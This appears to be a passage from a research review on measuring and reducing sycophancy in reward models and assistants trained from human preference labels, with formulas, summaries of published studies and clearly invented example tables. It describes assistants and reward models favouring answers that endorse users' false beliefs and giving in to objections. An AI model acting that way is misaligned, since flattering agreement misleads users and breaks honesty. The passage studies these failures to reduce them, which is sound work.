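$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x, a_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r(x, c_j)$$

where a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>n</sub> are the agreeing answers, c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>m</sub> are the correcting ones, and r is the reward model's score. Suppose a user believes in the 24-hour rule. If three agreeing answers score 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, and three correcting answers score 1.5, 1.1 and 1.0, the averages are 0.9 and 1.2. The gap is −0.3, so the reward model favours correction on this prompt.

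Two useful summaries of the gaps across many false-belief prompts are the average gap and the share of prompts with a positive gap, meaning that the reward model scores the user's mistake higher than the correct answer.

The share is easier to compare between reward models because it doesn't depend on the scale of their scores, which can depend on how consistent the raters were. If 70% of raters choose the correction, a reward model that fits their labels exactly has a gap of −0.85, and if 90% do, the gap is −2.20. The share is zero in both cases. But the share counts a gap of 0.01 the same as a gap of 2, so it can stay the same even when the gap improves a lot on prompts where the reward model was already right, and it makes sense to report both.

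Neither number is enough without true-belief prompts. A reward model that had learned to favour any answer that contradicts the user would have a negative gap on every false-belief prompt, which looks perfect. It would also have a negative gap on true-belief prompts, where the gap should be positive.

The paired prompts from the accuracy test are particularly useful here, because the reward model scores the same answers whether the user is right or wrong. When the user is wrong, a preference for agreement and a preference for the correct answer pull the gap in opposite directions. When the user is right, they pull in the same direction. If each preference is equally strong in both cases, then

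$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{right}} + \Delta_{\text{wrong}}}{2}, \qquad \text{correctness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{right}} - \Delta_{\text{wrong}}}{2}$$

where Δ<sub>right</sub> is the gap when the user is right and Δ<sub>wrong</sub> is the gap when the user is wrong. Here are invented results for three protocols:

| Labels used for training | Gap when the user is wrong | Gap when the user is right | Preference for agreement | Preference for the correct answer |
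|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "Reward disagreement" | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Source lookup | −0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The instruction to reward disagreement made the reward model penalise agreement but did not increase its preference for correct answers. Source lookup doubled the preference for correct answers and left the preference for agreement unchanged. The two new protocols would nevertheless score equally well on a test with only false-belief prompts.

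The answers being scored can distort the measurement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a correct one, and praising the user, as in "You are fantastic". If only the agreeing answers include praise, a reward model that gives praise higher scores will seem to reward agreement. The researcher can add the same praise to both types of answer, or remove it from both. All the reward models should score the same set of answers, because the averages depend on which answers are included.

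### Tests of existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps in three publicly available reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human preferences. The prompts came from existing question sets, mainly TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenged an answer the assistant had already given.

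For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user's view and 64 correcting answers by instructing it to put accuracy first. The gap was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This rate was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were not noticeably better.

These reward models therefore scored the correction higher on most prompts, but scored the user's mistake higher on a large minority. The exact rate is uncertain because the researchers didn't control for the answers' length or emotional tone. They acknowledge that a reward model might score the agreeing answers higher because their style is more encouraging.

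A positive gap can also occur because the reward model lacks the relevant knowledge. For example, one question in the study is whether muscle turns into fat, and a model may score the wrong answer higher even when the user has no opinion. Scoring the same claims after a neutral question would show how often this happens. A few of the prompts also contain nothing to correct. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

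In 2023, Sharma and colleagues used the reward model that helped train Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare sycophantic and correcting answers on 266 misconceptions. When the correction simply told the user that the belief was wrong, the sycophantic answer scored higher 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

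The 95% figure probably reflects a preference for fuller answers more than a preference for agreement, since a bare correction says little more than that the claim is wrong. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, but that comparison still favours the sycophantic answers because the researchers selected them with another Anthropic reward model.

The 45% and the 30–40% found by Shapira and colleagues measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't show a worse result. The 45% is the share of single pairs in which the sycophantic answer scored higher, on the hardest misconceptions only. The 30–40% is the share of prompts on which 64 agreeing answers scored higher on average than 64 correcting ones. Neither study can show how much the labelling protocol mattered, because neither included a matching reward model trained on labels from a different protocol.

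### Giving raters guidance and tools

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a labelling protocol can change a reward model. The same raters checked existing preference data in three ways. In the simplest, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the second, they also saw a language model's notes on the type of task, how subjective it was, what the user probably wanted and how to judge that pair.

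In the third, raters followed a detailed protocol and could use search engines and language models. They had to use a search engine for tasks that involved checking facts, and have a language model run any code whose correctness was in question. They weren't allowed to leave the judgement entirely to a language model.

The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on general benchmarks. Adding the data checked in the simplest way raised the average to 71.4 (+0.4 points). With data checked using the notes, the average was 72.1 (+1.1), and with data checked using the full protocol, it was 74.2 (+3.2).

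Raters used each method on a different set of pairs so that they wouldn't remember their earlier choices. The researchers chose the three sets to be similar, and they trained a reward model on each before the experiment to confirm this. The models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain is too small to mean much, and the 0.7-point advantage of the notes over the simplest method is only just larger than the initial difference. The full protocol's further gain of 2.1 points is much harder to explain by differences between the sets.

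The tools may not have caused the gain. The full protocol combined search, language models and detailed rules, and any of these could have produced it. Because the same people used all three methods, practice would also have helped whichever method came last. Raters were deciding which existing labels to trust, so if a stricter protocol led them to reject more pairs, it also changed the amount of training data.

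Another of their results supports the view that correcting labels improves a reward model. They reversed the labels that their checks had marked as wrong and added those pairs to the training data. The average score of their best reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6, and its score on the factual questions from Malik and colleagues rose from 84.6% to 87.9%. The extra data alone probably doesn't explain these gains, because adding 12 million unchecked pairs in an earlier test had not improved on the starting model.

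When language models filtered the data without human guidance, the average rose by only 0.1 points, while human filtering gave a 2.3-point gain over the starting model. Newer language models may well do better.

None of these scores measures agreement bias. Search tools should help a reward model recognise correct answers, and the higher averages are consistent with that, but a reward model can improve in this way and still favour agreement as much as before. Liu and colleagues found that gains on one popular benchmark often did not carry over to others, which is another reason not to use a general score in place of measuring the reward gap.

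### From raters' instructions to a driving task

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments closer to the design described here. The researchers randomly assigned people to different ways of giving preferences, trained a reward function on each group's choices, and measured how well a simulated driver performed when it followed that reward function. People learned the rules of a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid, loses points for each move and earns points for reaching a goal. They then compared pairs of short paths rather than pairs of texts.

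The researchers wanted people to choose the way the learning algorithm assumed they did. One common assumption is that people prefer the path that scores more points along the way. Another is that they prefer the path with better decisions, even if the points come later. A third, which matters only when chance affects the outcome, is that they also consider how promising the vehicle's final position is.

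The experiments tested three kinds of change. Some people saw the relevant score next to each path. Others were trained to judge paths, using either the game they later rated or a different one. For a third set of people, only the question changed, from the control group's "Which path do you prefer?" to versions such as "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

To see how useful each group's choices were, the researchers split them into equal-sized batches and learned a reward function from each batch. They repeated this with ten random splits and counted how often the resulting driver was nearly perfect, meaning it scored more than 90% of the way from random driving to the best possible score.

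| What changed | Intended basis for choices | Did choices move as intended? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shown | points | yes | yes |
| Scores shown | decisions | yes | yes |
| Training on the same game | points | yes | no, it got worse |
| Training on the same game | decisions | yes | yes |
| Training on a different game | points | yes | yes |
| Training on a different game | decisions | no | yes |
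| Question only | points | yes, slightly | yes |
| Question only | decisions | no clear change | yes |
| Question only, with chance | points and final position | no clear change | yes |
| Question only, with chance | decisions | no clear change | mixed |

The learned reward functions usually improved, but changes in people's choices did not reliably predict changes in the reward function. People trained to count points chose as the researchers wanted, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the points-based method itself, which may not give the algorithm enough information to identify the right reward function. Training on a different game had no clear effect on people's choices, but the learned reward function still improved. The researchers suspect that this training tired people.

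Some of these mismatches may be due to chance. The groups had only nine or ten people each, except in the experiment that showed scores, which had about 40 per group. The significance tests also overstate the evidence because they compare individual choices, and choices by the same person tend to be alike. For example, if ten people make 50 choices each and the correlation between choices by the same person is 0.05, the 500 choices provide about as much information as 145 independent ones. The researchers judged the last column by comparing graphs, without a statistical test.

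The last steps are also much easier in the game than with an assistant. A computer can find the best route for any reward function on a small grid, so a poor result suggests a problem with the reward function or the choices behind it. With an assistant, the training could also be the cause. Still, the experiments show that changing a single question can affect what a system learns, and that a researcher who examines only the labels may reach the wrong conclusion about a protocol.

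### Adding a known amount of bias

A researcher can also change the labels directly instead of relying on a protocol to change them. *From Constitutions to Control* reports such an experiment on gender bias. Each label indicated which of two jobs an assistant should recommend to someone, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers reversed some of the labels that went against the stereotype, with a larger proportion reversed in each successive set. They trained reward models on each set, then used each reward model to select answers for training an assistant.

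With ordinary reward models, the more biased the labels were, the more stereotyped the assistant's recommendations became. The effect also appeared in film recommendations, although the researchers had only altered labels about jobs. A second type of reward model, which adds up separate scores for specific behaviours, passed on very little of the bias. One of its scores measured whether men and women were treated differently, but none measured which of them benefited, so the model had little way to learn the stereotype. A comparison of labelling protocols could therefore give different results depending on the kind of reward model the company uses.

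The same method would help interpret a disappointing result in a test of agreement bias. The researcher could change 5%, 10% and 20% of the control group's labels on false-belief items from the endorsing answer to the correcting one, and train a reward model on each version. If changing 10% of the labels barely affects the reward gap, the researcher shouldn't expect a protocol that improves the labels by ten percentage points to affect it much either. The researcher would then need more data or a better reward model before concluding that the protocol had failed.

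*From Constitutions to Control* also compares different models as raters under the same constitution. The reward model fitted to Gemma's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight, but the weight was close to zero for Alibaba's Qwen and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. So the choice of rater may matter even when the instructions stay the same. However, each model also scored how sycophantic the answers were, so the weights could differ because the models identified sycophancy differently rather than because they favoured it to different degrees.

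### Labels that favour disagreement

No published study appears to have trained one reward model on labels from raters told to reward honest disagreement and another on labels from a matched control group. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes the nearest experiment, in which researchers trained two small open models, from Mistral and Google, on 1,000 pairs each. They trained one version on labels that favoured answers disagreeing with a user who was wrong, and another on the same prompts with the labels shuffled at random. They also tested the original models without extra training.

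The researchers included opinions on both sides so that the models wouldn't learn to disagree with everything. But they constructed the labels themselves, so the experiment can't show whether human raters would produce similar labels if told to reward disagreement. They also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

A researcher who uses DPO can still calculate a reward gap. The method treats an answer as having a high reward if training has made the assistant more likely to give it:

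$$r(x, y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained assistant gives answer y to prompt x, π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x) is the same probability before training, and β is a constant that sets the scale of the reward. The formula leaves out a term that depends only on the prompt, because it cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards. If training doubles the probability of a correcting answer and halves that of an agreeing one, and β is 0.1, the agreeing answer's reward minus the correcting answer's is 0.1 × (ln 0.5 − ln 2), or about −0.14.

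Any comparison of protocols would benefit from a reward model trained on shuffled labels. This model trains on the same pairs for the same length of time but learns nothing reliable about which answers raters prefer. If it scores agreement about as highly as the reward models trained on real labels, the preference for agreement probably came from the base model or the training procedure, and a new protocol will have to do more than remove bias from the labels.

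## Why a gain in label accuracy can vanish in the reward model

A new protocol can make labels clearly more accurate on false-belief items and still produce a reward model that favours agreement about as much as the old one did. This can happen even when the training worked properly. For example, the corrected labels may be a tiny share of the data, or the preference for agreement may come from the language model underlying the reward model.

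### Few labels concern false beliefs

A test set for labelling protocols consists of mixed pairs, but most pairs in ordinary preference data are not mixed. Suppose 5,000 of a company's 100,000 pairs are mixed pairs in which the user's belief is false. If a new protocol raises accuracy on those 5,000 from 50% to 70%, it corrects a net 1,000 labels, or 1% of the dataset.

The 5% is an invented figure, and the real share could easily be lower. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge the answers in Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the preference data for the open model OLMo 3. Only about 6% agreed with a view the user had expressed, including cases where the user was right. HH-RLHF has more relevant examples, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a user claim in at least 36% of the examples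 they sampled from it, though many of those claims were valid.

The other labels are also noisy. Wu notes that researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's raters only about 63% of the time. If two groups of raters agreed at that rate, their labels would differ on 37,000 of the 100,000 pairs even under the same protocol. Most of these differences would cancel out, but they would still make an effect of 1,000 labels hard to detect.

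Dilution can do harm because what the reward model learns from the other 95,000 pairs also affects how it scores the 5,000 mixed pairs. If it learned about each kind of prompt separately, 5,000 labels could teach it a good deal about false beliefs. To test for dilution, the researcher can retrain both protocols' reward models on data in which each mixed pair appears five times, which raises their share from 5% to about 21%. If the two reward gaps now differ, the labels had improved but were too rare for the improvement to appear in the reward model. Repeating pairs also repeats the raters' mistakes, so collecting labels on more mixed pairs is better if the budget allows.

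### Win rates and log-odds

Every wrong label lowers label accuracy by the same amount, but its effect on the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula depends on the win rate. Raising an agreeing answer's win rate against a correction from 50% to 60% increases the difference between their scores by 0.41, while raising it from 2% to 12% increases the difference by 1.90. The average reward gap can therefore go up while the average win rate goes down.

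Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic that measures what the reward model actually fits:

$$B_F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[F^{-1}\big(P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)\big)\right]$$

For a prompt x, y<sub>1</sub> is an agreeing answer and y<sub>0</sub> is a correcting one, both sampled from the policy before training. P<sub>x</sub> is the probability that raters prefer y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>0</sub>, and F is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. In the Bradley-Terry formula, F is the logistic function, so the statistic is the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer.

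An invented example shows how accuracy and the statistic can move in opposite directions. A user believes in the 24-hour rule, and raters compare each of five equally common answers that agree with the user against the same correction. Four give a plausible reason for waiting. The fifth says the police fine people who call too early, and hardly anyone chooses it. Under a new protocol, raters look up the rule. This makes them a little more sceptical of the plausible answers, but they have less time to read and sometimes miss the absurd claim about fines.

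| | Old protocol: win rate | Old protocol: log-odds | New protocol: win rate | New protocol: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four plausible answers | 65% | +0.62 | 60% | +0.41 |
| The absurd answer | 2% | −3.89 | 20% | −1.39 |
| Average of all five | 52.4% | −0.28 | 52.0% | +0.05 |

The labels improve slightly, with raters choosing the correction 48.0% of the time instead of 47.6%. But the statistic changes from negative to positive, so the reward model now scores agreeing answers higher on average.

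Under both protocols, the four plausible answers score higher than the correction, so a company that selects the highest-scoring answer would get one of the four. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the old protocol is safer. The average gap matters most when training changes the policy only slightly.

Reversals like this are also unlikely when raters clearly favour one side. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers can win almost every comparison and still have a lower average score, but the proof relies on a few answers that lose by enormous margins. For agreeing answers to win three-quarters of comparisons and still score lower on average, some of them would have to win only about once in 50,000 comparisons. Reversals are more realistic when raters are split nearly evenly, as in the example.

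### When the statistic predicts the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 4 connects the statistic to the reward gap, Δ(x):

$$\Delta(x) > 0 \iff B_F(x) > 0$$

Their proof in fact shows that the two are equal. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of labels and a reward model that can give any answer any score. It also assumes that some set of scores, when passed through the reward model's function F, reproduces all the raters' choice probabilities.

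Real raters can easily violate the last assumption. The Bradley-Terry formula requires log-odds to add up, so if A beats B with log-odds of 1 and B beats C with log-odds of 1, A must beat C with log-odds of 2. Raters who judge one pair mainly on accuracy and another mainly on tone may break this rule. The reward model then can't fit every pair exactly, and training trades off errors across all of them, including pairs in which both answers agree with the user or both correct the user. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the statistic is +0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07.

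Theorem 5 covers Bradley-Terry reward models that don't fit the choices perfectly. It says that

$$\Delta(x) \geq B_{\text{BT}}(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs. The theorem assumes that the true and predicted probabilities on these pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ. It still assumes unlimited labels.

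This guarantee is weak when the statistic is close to zero. If all the probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, a statistic of +0.05 guarantees a positive gap only when the average error is below about 0.8 percentage points. Lopsided choices weaken it further. The same argument applies to negative statistics. With a 2% win rate in the data, the old protocol's −0.28 guarantees a negative gap only when the average error is below about 0.6 points. If the error is larger, the gap may still have the same sign as the statistic, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

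It therefore makes sense to report the average log-odds on mixed pairs as well as label accuracy, although the log-odds are harder to estimate. With 100 labels on each of the five pairs in the example, the standard error of the old protocol's average log-odds would be about 0.17, more than half the average itself. Most of that uncertainty comes from the absurd answer, which would win about twice in 100 comparisons. If it never won, its log-odds would be minus infinity, and the researcher would need the same kind of correction as for d′.

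### Biases from the base model

A reward model starts as a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, and preference labels only adjust it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the original model's values remain afterwards. They had each of ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

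Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love". Llama and Gemma themselves differed in the same way before any preference training.

They then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed early in training, and levelled off about a third of the way through without closing.

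The researchers also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, and found that it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team had used a training method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

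The study shows that identical labels can produce different reward models, and that a difference from pretraining can persist after training on far more labels than most protocol experiments would collect. It measured preferences for single words about values, not sycophancy, so it doesn't show that base models make reward models prefer agreement.

Using the same base model for both protocols keeps the comparison fair but doesn't remove the base model's bias. Suppose this bias adds 0.5 to the reward gap on false-belief prompts, whatever the labels, where a positive gap means the reward model scores the false belief higher. If the old labels alone would produce a gap of +0.2 and the new ones a gap of −0.3, the measured gaps are +0.7 and +0.2. The new protocol has reduced the gap by 0.5, but the reward model still favors the false belief.

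### Features that reward models exaggerate

Reward models can also rely on superficial features of an answer more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to increase one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They compared four reward models' choices with the majority choice of three people on 100 pairs per feature.

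On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. For example, the reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7%. The reward models chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

The reward models seem to have exaggerated the correlation with length and vagueness in their training labels. Those labels came from other raters, but a difference between raters is a poor explanation for these two features, because the training labels correlated with them about as much as the new raters' choices did. A difference between raters may partly explain the result for jargon, which was more popular in the training labels.

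For sycophancy, by contrast, the reward models didn't exaggerate people's preference overall. People chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time, and the models chose it at a similar or slightly lower rate. But the models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Some of this disagreement probably comes from noise in the human verdicts, since the three people often disagreed with one another.

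The researchers tried to correct the reward models by adding 500 training pairs in which a sycophantic answer always lost. The reward models then chose sycophantic answers 7.9 percentage points less often, but their disagreement with people rose to 44.4%. With only 100 test pairs, chance could explain both changes.

When acting as raters, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. These are older models, and current ones may do better. But a company that replaces human raters with a model could still add a bias toward agreement that wasn't in its human labels.

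The sycophancy test used opinions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the rewritten answers validated the user's perspective and copied the user's language. The test therefore measures an agreeable tone more than the endorsement of false beliefs.

The length problem that the study found could still affect a better labelling protocol. If raters with access to sources choose corrections more often, and those corrections tend to be longer, the reward model may learn mainly to favour length, which helps a long false answer as much as a long true one.

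### A hypothesis about warranted agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that labels that reward agreement with users who are right may teach a reward model to favour agreement in general. They based this hypothesis on the labels and didn't train a reward model to test it.

The effect could be large if the reward model can't distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong. In a hypothetical example, users are right in 80% of the mixed pairs, and a new protocol makes raters less willing to endorse false beliefs.

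| | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Raters choose the agreeing answer when the user is right | 85% | 85% |
| Raters choose the agreeing answer when the user is wrong | 50% | 30% |
| Raters choose the agreeing answer overall | 78% | 74% |
| Reward gap on false beliefs if the reward model can tell who is right | 0 | −0.85 |
| Reward gap on false beliefs if it can't | +1.27 | +1.05 |

A reward model that can distinguish true beliefs from false ones would learn to favour corrections of the false ones. One that can't would give every agreeing answer the same bonus, which depends on how often raters choose agreeing answers overall. The new protocol hardly changes that rate, so the reward model would still strongly favour answers that agree with false beliefs, even though 70% of raters now choose the correction. Real reward models are probably somewhere in between, and more accurate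 about the 24-hour rule than about an obscure point of tax law.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how labels treat valid and invalid claims and reweighting the data before training. In the example, giving the two kinds of user equal weight would reduce the new protocol's bonus from 1.05 to 0.30. The reward model would still slightly favour false beliefs, because reweighting can't supply facts the model lacks.

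A researcher could test the hypothesis by training reward models on equal-sized sets of mixed pairs in which users are right 20%, 50% or 80% of the time. The same raters would label all the pairs under one protocol. If the hypothesis is correct, the reward gap on a separate set of false-belief prompts should rise with the share of users who are right. The effect should be smaller on topics the base model knows well.

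### Changes that standard accuracy misses

Even when a protocol changes the reward model, the usual test, pairwise accuracy, may not detect the change. Pairwise accuracy is the percentage of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the answer that raters preferred higher than the other answer. Wu measured how much pairwise accuracy changes when the training labels get worse by a known amount.

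Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of them. One type of reward model had 86 million parameters and the other 2 billion. Wu then tested both on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. These are the results for the smaller one:

| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (points) | Test pairs on which the reward model's choice reversed |
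|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Wu also recorded the margin, which is the average score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. It fell much faster than accuracy. By fitted curves, the smaller reward model's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and the larger model's margin halved at 32.6%.

Random swaps affect the margin more than accuracy because they mostly weaken preferences instead of reversing them. If 90% of raters prefer one answer and 10% of their labels are swapped, the share falls to 82%. The log-odds fall 31%, from 2.20 to 1.52, but most labels still favor the same answer, so a reward model that fits the labels has the same accuracy as before.

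An improvement that affects only a few labels would be even harder to detect. If swapping 10% of the labels lowers the reward model's accuracy by 0.9 points, correcting 1% of them might raise it by about 0.1 points. The standard error of that accuracy on a test of 8,552 pairs is about 0.5 points.

Random swaps are also a mild kind of error. Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins and, separately, on the 30% with the largest. Swapping the small-margin pairs reversed the smaller reward model's choice on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as swapping half of all labels at random. Swapping the large-margin pairs reversed it on 23%. The larger reward model showed the same pattern.

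Agreement bias may be more like the damaging case, where the labels on all the close pairs are swapped. Raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, such as a persuasive endorsement against a dry correction, and the mistakes tend to go in the same direction. Like swapped labels, they could teach the reward model the opposite preference on those pairs instead of just adding noise. A protocol that fixes errors on close pairs might help more than you would expect from the number of corrected labels. Wu's experiment didn't test this, because it only made labels worse.

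Wu also checked whether swapping labels affected which answers the reward models chose. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, and each reward model picked the best of up to 64. Wu then scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on unaltered labels. When that model also picked the answers, best-of-N selection raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as Wu swapped more labels, and with 50% swapped, the chosen answers scored no better than random ones.

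The damaged reward models' own scores did not reveal this. They rose as N increased, even for the reward model trained on 50% swapped labels, because the highest of 64 scores is always at least as high as the highest of the first 16. A company therefore can't judge a protocol by the scores its assistant gets from the reward model trained under that protocol.

The size of the loss is harder to interpret, because the judge was a reward model trained on HH-RLHF and would share any agreement bias in the original labels. Wu puts the error rate in those labels at 10–15%, so the half-effect points refer to errors added to the existing ones. Both reward models were also small, and bad labels may affect larger ones less.

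Wu used a more sensitive test, training five smaller reward models for each condition and comparing their results statistically, and could detect when even 10% of labels had been swapped. Companies rarely have a reward model trained on clean labels for comparison, but an experiment on protocols can use the control group's reward model. The researcher can compare the two models' margins on the same pairs, though this shows only whether the models differ, not which is better.

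### Sycophancy from neutral-looking answers

The problems so far concern what a reward model learns about agreement from labels. Blank and colleagues found that training on preferences can make an assistant more sycophantic even when the labels already favour correction. They studied DPO, which has no separate reward model.

The sycophancy test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected, for example by saying "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." The sycophancy rate was how often the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 such objections. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% afterwards.

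This behaviour didn't seem to come from the preference data. Blank and colleagues found only 11 pairs out of 260,000 in which the user corrected a fact, and none showed the assistant giving up a correct answer. Their model judge rated preferred answers no more agreeable than rejected ones overall. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

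The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In nearly half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to objections about 22 times as often. If model C writes all the preferred answers and model R all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(x, y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

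where p<sub>C</sub> and p<sub>R</sub> are the probabilities that each model writes answer y to prompt x. This rewards anything that C does more often than R. Giving in to an objection is one of those things, even if no training pair shows it.

To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 assistants on answers from different pairs of models to the same prompts. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the assistants' rates. When they swapped the roles of the two Qwen models, the assistant's rate fell to 0.6%, well below its starting rate. The swap also made the assistant much worse at answering the questions, so that result is less informative than the overall pattern.

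Six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers raised sycophancy about as much as DPO did, or more. Training the assistant only to imitate the preferred answers raised it less than half as much. So the contrast between the two answers seems to matter as well as the content of the preferred one.

The researchers couldn't find a small set of examples responsible for the effect. They removed up to 60,000 suspect pairs, using a method that had worked for another unwanted behaviour, and the assistant was about as sycophantic as before. When they trained on random subsets of the data from the two Qwen models, about 75,000 pairs were enough to reach the original level of sycophancy.

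Relabelling for agreement bias would probably not solve this problem. Even if a protocol made every label correct on pairs involving false beliefs, most of the other pairs would keep their labels, and the preferred answer in those pairs would still come from the more sycophantic model.

More accurate labels could even make the assistant more sycophantic. Suppose raters choose between answers from the two Qwen models, and the larger model's answer is always better. For mixed data, Blank and colleagues average the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the preferred answers, and separately those of the models that wrote the rejected ones. If raters correctly choose the larger model's answer 70% of the time, these averages are 9.7% and 4.5%, and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.77. If a better protocol raises raters' accuracy to 90%, the averages become 12.3% and 1.9%, and the logarithm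 rises to 1.87. In their experiments, assistants tended to be more sycophantic when this logarithm was higher.

It isn't clear how widely the finding applies. The assistants had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covered only one kind of sycophancy. DPO doesn't always have this effect. In Tülu 3, an open model whose preference data came from a large pool of models, sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. Yang and colleagues also found that preference training raised sycophancy only slightly on average.

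Blank and colleagues didn't train a separate reward model either. But the formula for r(x, y) also gives the best-fitting scores for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same pairs, so the problem could plausibly arise there too. A researcher comparing protocols can reduce the risk by having the same model write both answers in each pair. If the data must include answers from several models, the researcher should measure how sycophantic each model is and report how often raters chose its answers under each protocol.

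## Testing the assistant trained with each reward model

In the last test, the researcher trains copies of one starting policy against the reward model from each labelling protocol, then compares how the resulting assistants treat users who are wrong, users who are right and users who state no opinion. No published study appears to have done this for a protocol meant to reduce agreement bias, but related experiments show what the test could find and how it could miss a real improvement in the labels.

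### Optimising the same policy against each reward model

Best-of-N takes less compute because it involves no further training. The researcher draws 64 answers to each prompt, scores them with both reward models, and records each model's highest-scoring answer among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. Because both models score the same answers, any difference in the selections comes from their scores.

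Reinforcement learning takes much more compute, but it can teach the policy to write answers that it would rarely have written before. The researcher runs it several times for each protocol, varying the penalty for drifting from the starting policy and keeping the prompts and other settings the same. If the researcher has already trained five reward models on each set of labels, it makes sense to train one assistant with each, because five assistants trained with a single reward model would all share its quirks.

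Assistants trained with the same penalty can be optimised by different amounts. If a new protocol makes raters more consistent, its reward model will score answers further apart, and the policy will change more before the penalty stops it. The researcher can rescale the scores, but that removes part of the benefit of having consistent raters. It is better to plot each assistant's behaviour against its distance from the starting policy.

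The researcher judges success by checking the answers against known facts. The reward model's own scores are unsuitable for this because, in Wu's best-of-N check, they rose even when the selected answers got no better.

### Three error rates

Unwarranted agreement is how often the assistant endorses a false belief that the user has stated. Unwarranted pushback is how often it rejects a true one. The third rate is how often it gives the false answer when the user states no opinion, which separates sycophancy from ignorance. Here are invented results for a starting policy and three assistants trained from it:

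| | Starting policy | Ordinary instructions | "Reward disagreement" | Source lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a false belief the user states | 25% | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| Rejects a true belief the user states | 5% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Gives the false answer when the user states no opinion | 12% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Extra errors when the user states the false belief (points) | 13 | 18 | 3 | 10 |

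Both new protocols roughly halve unwarranted agreement compared with ordinary instructions. The instruction to reward disagreement does this by making the assistant contradict users more often, including many who are right. Source lookup makes the assistant better informed, but the assistant's error rate is still 10 points higher when a user states the false belief.

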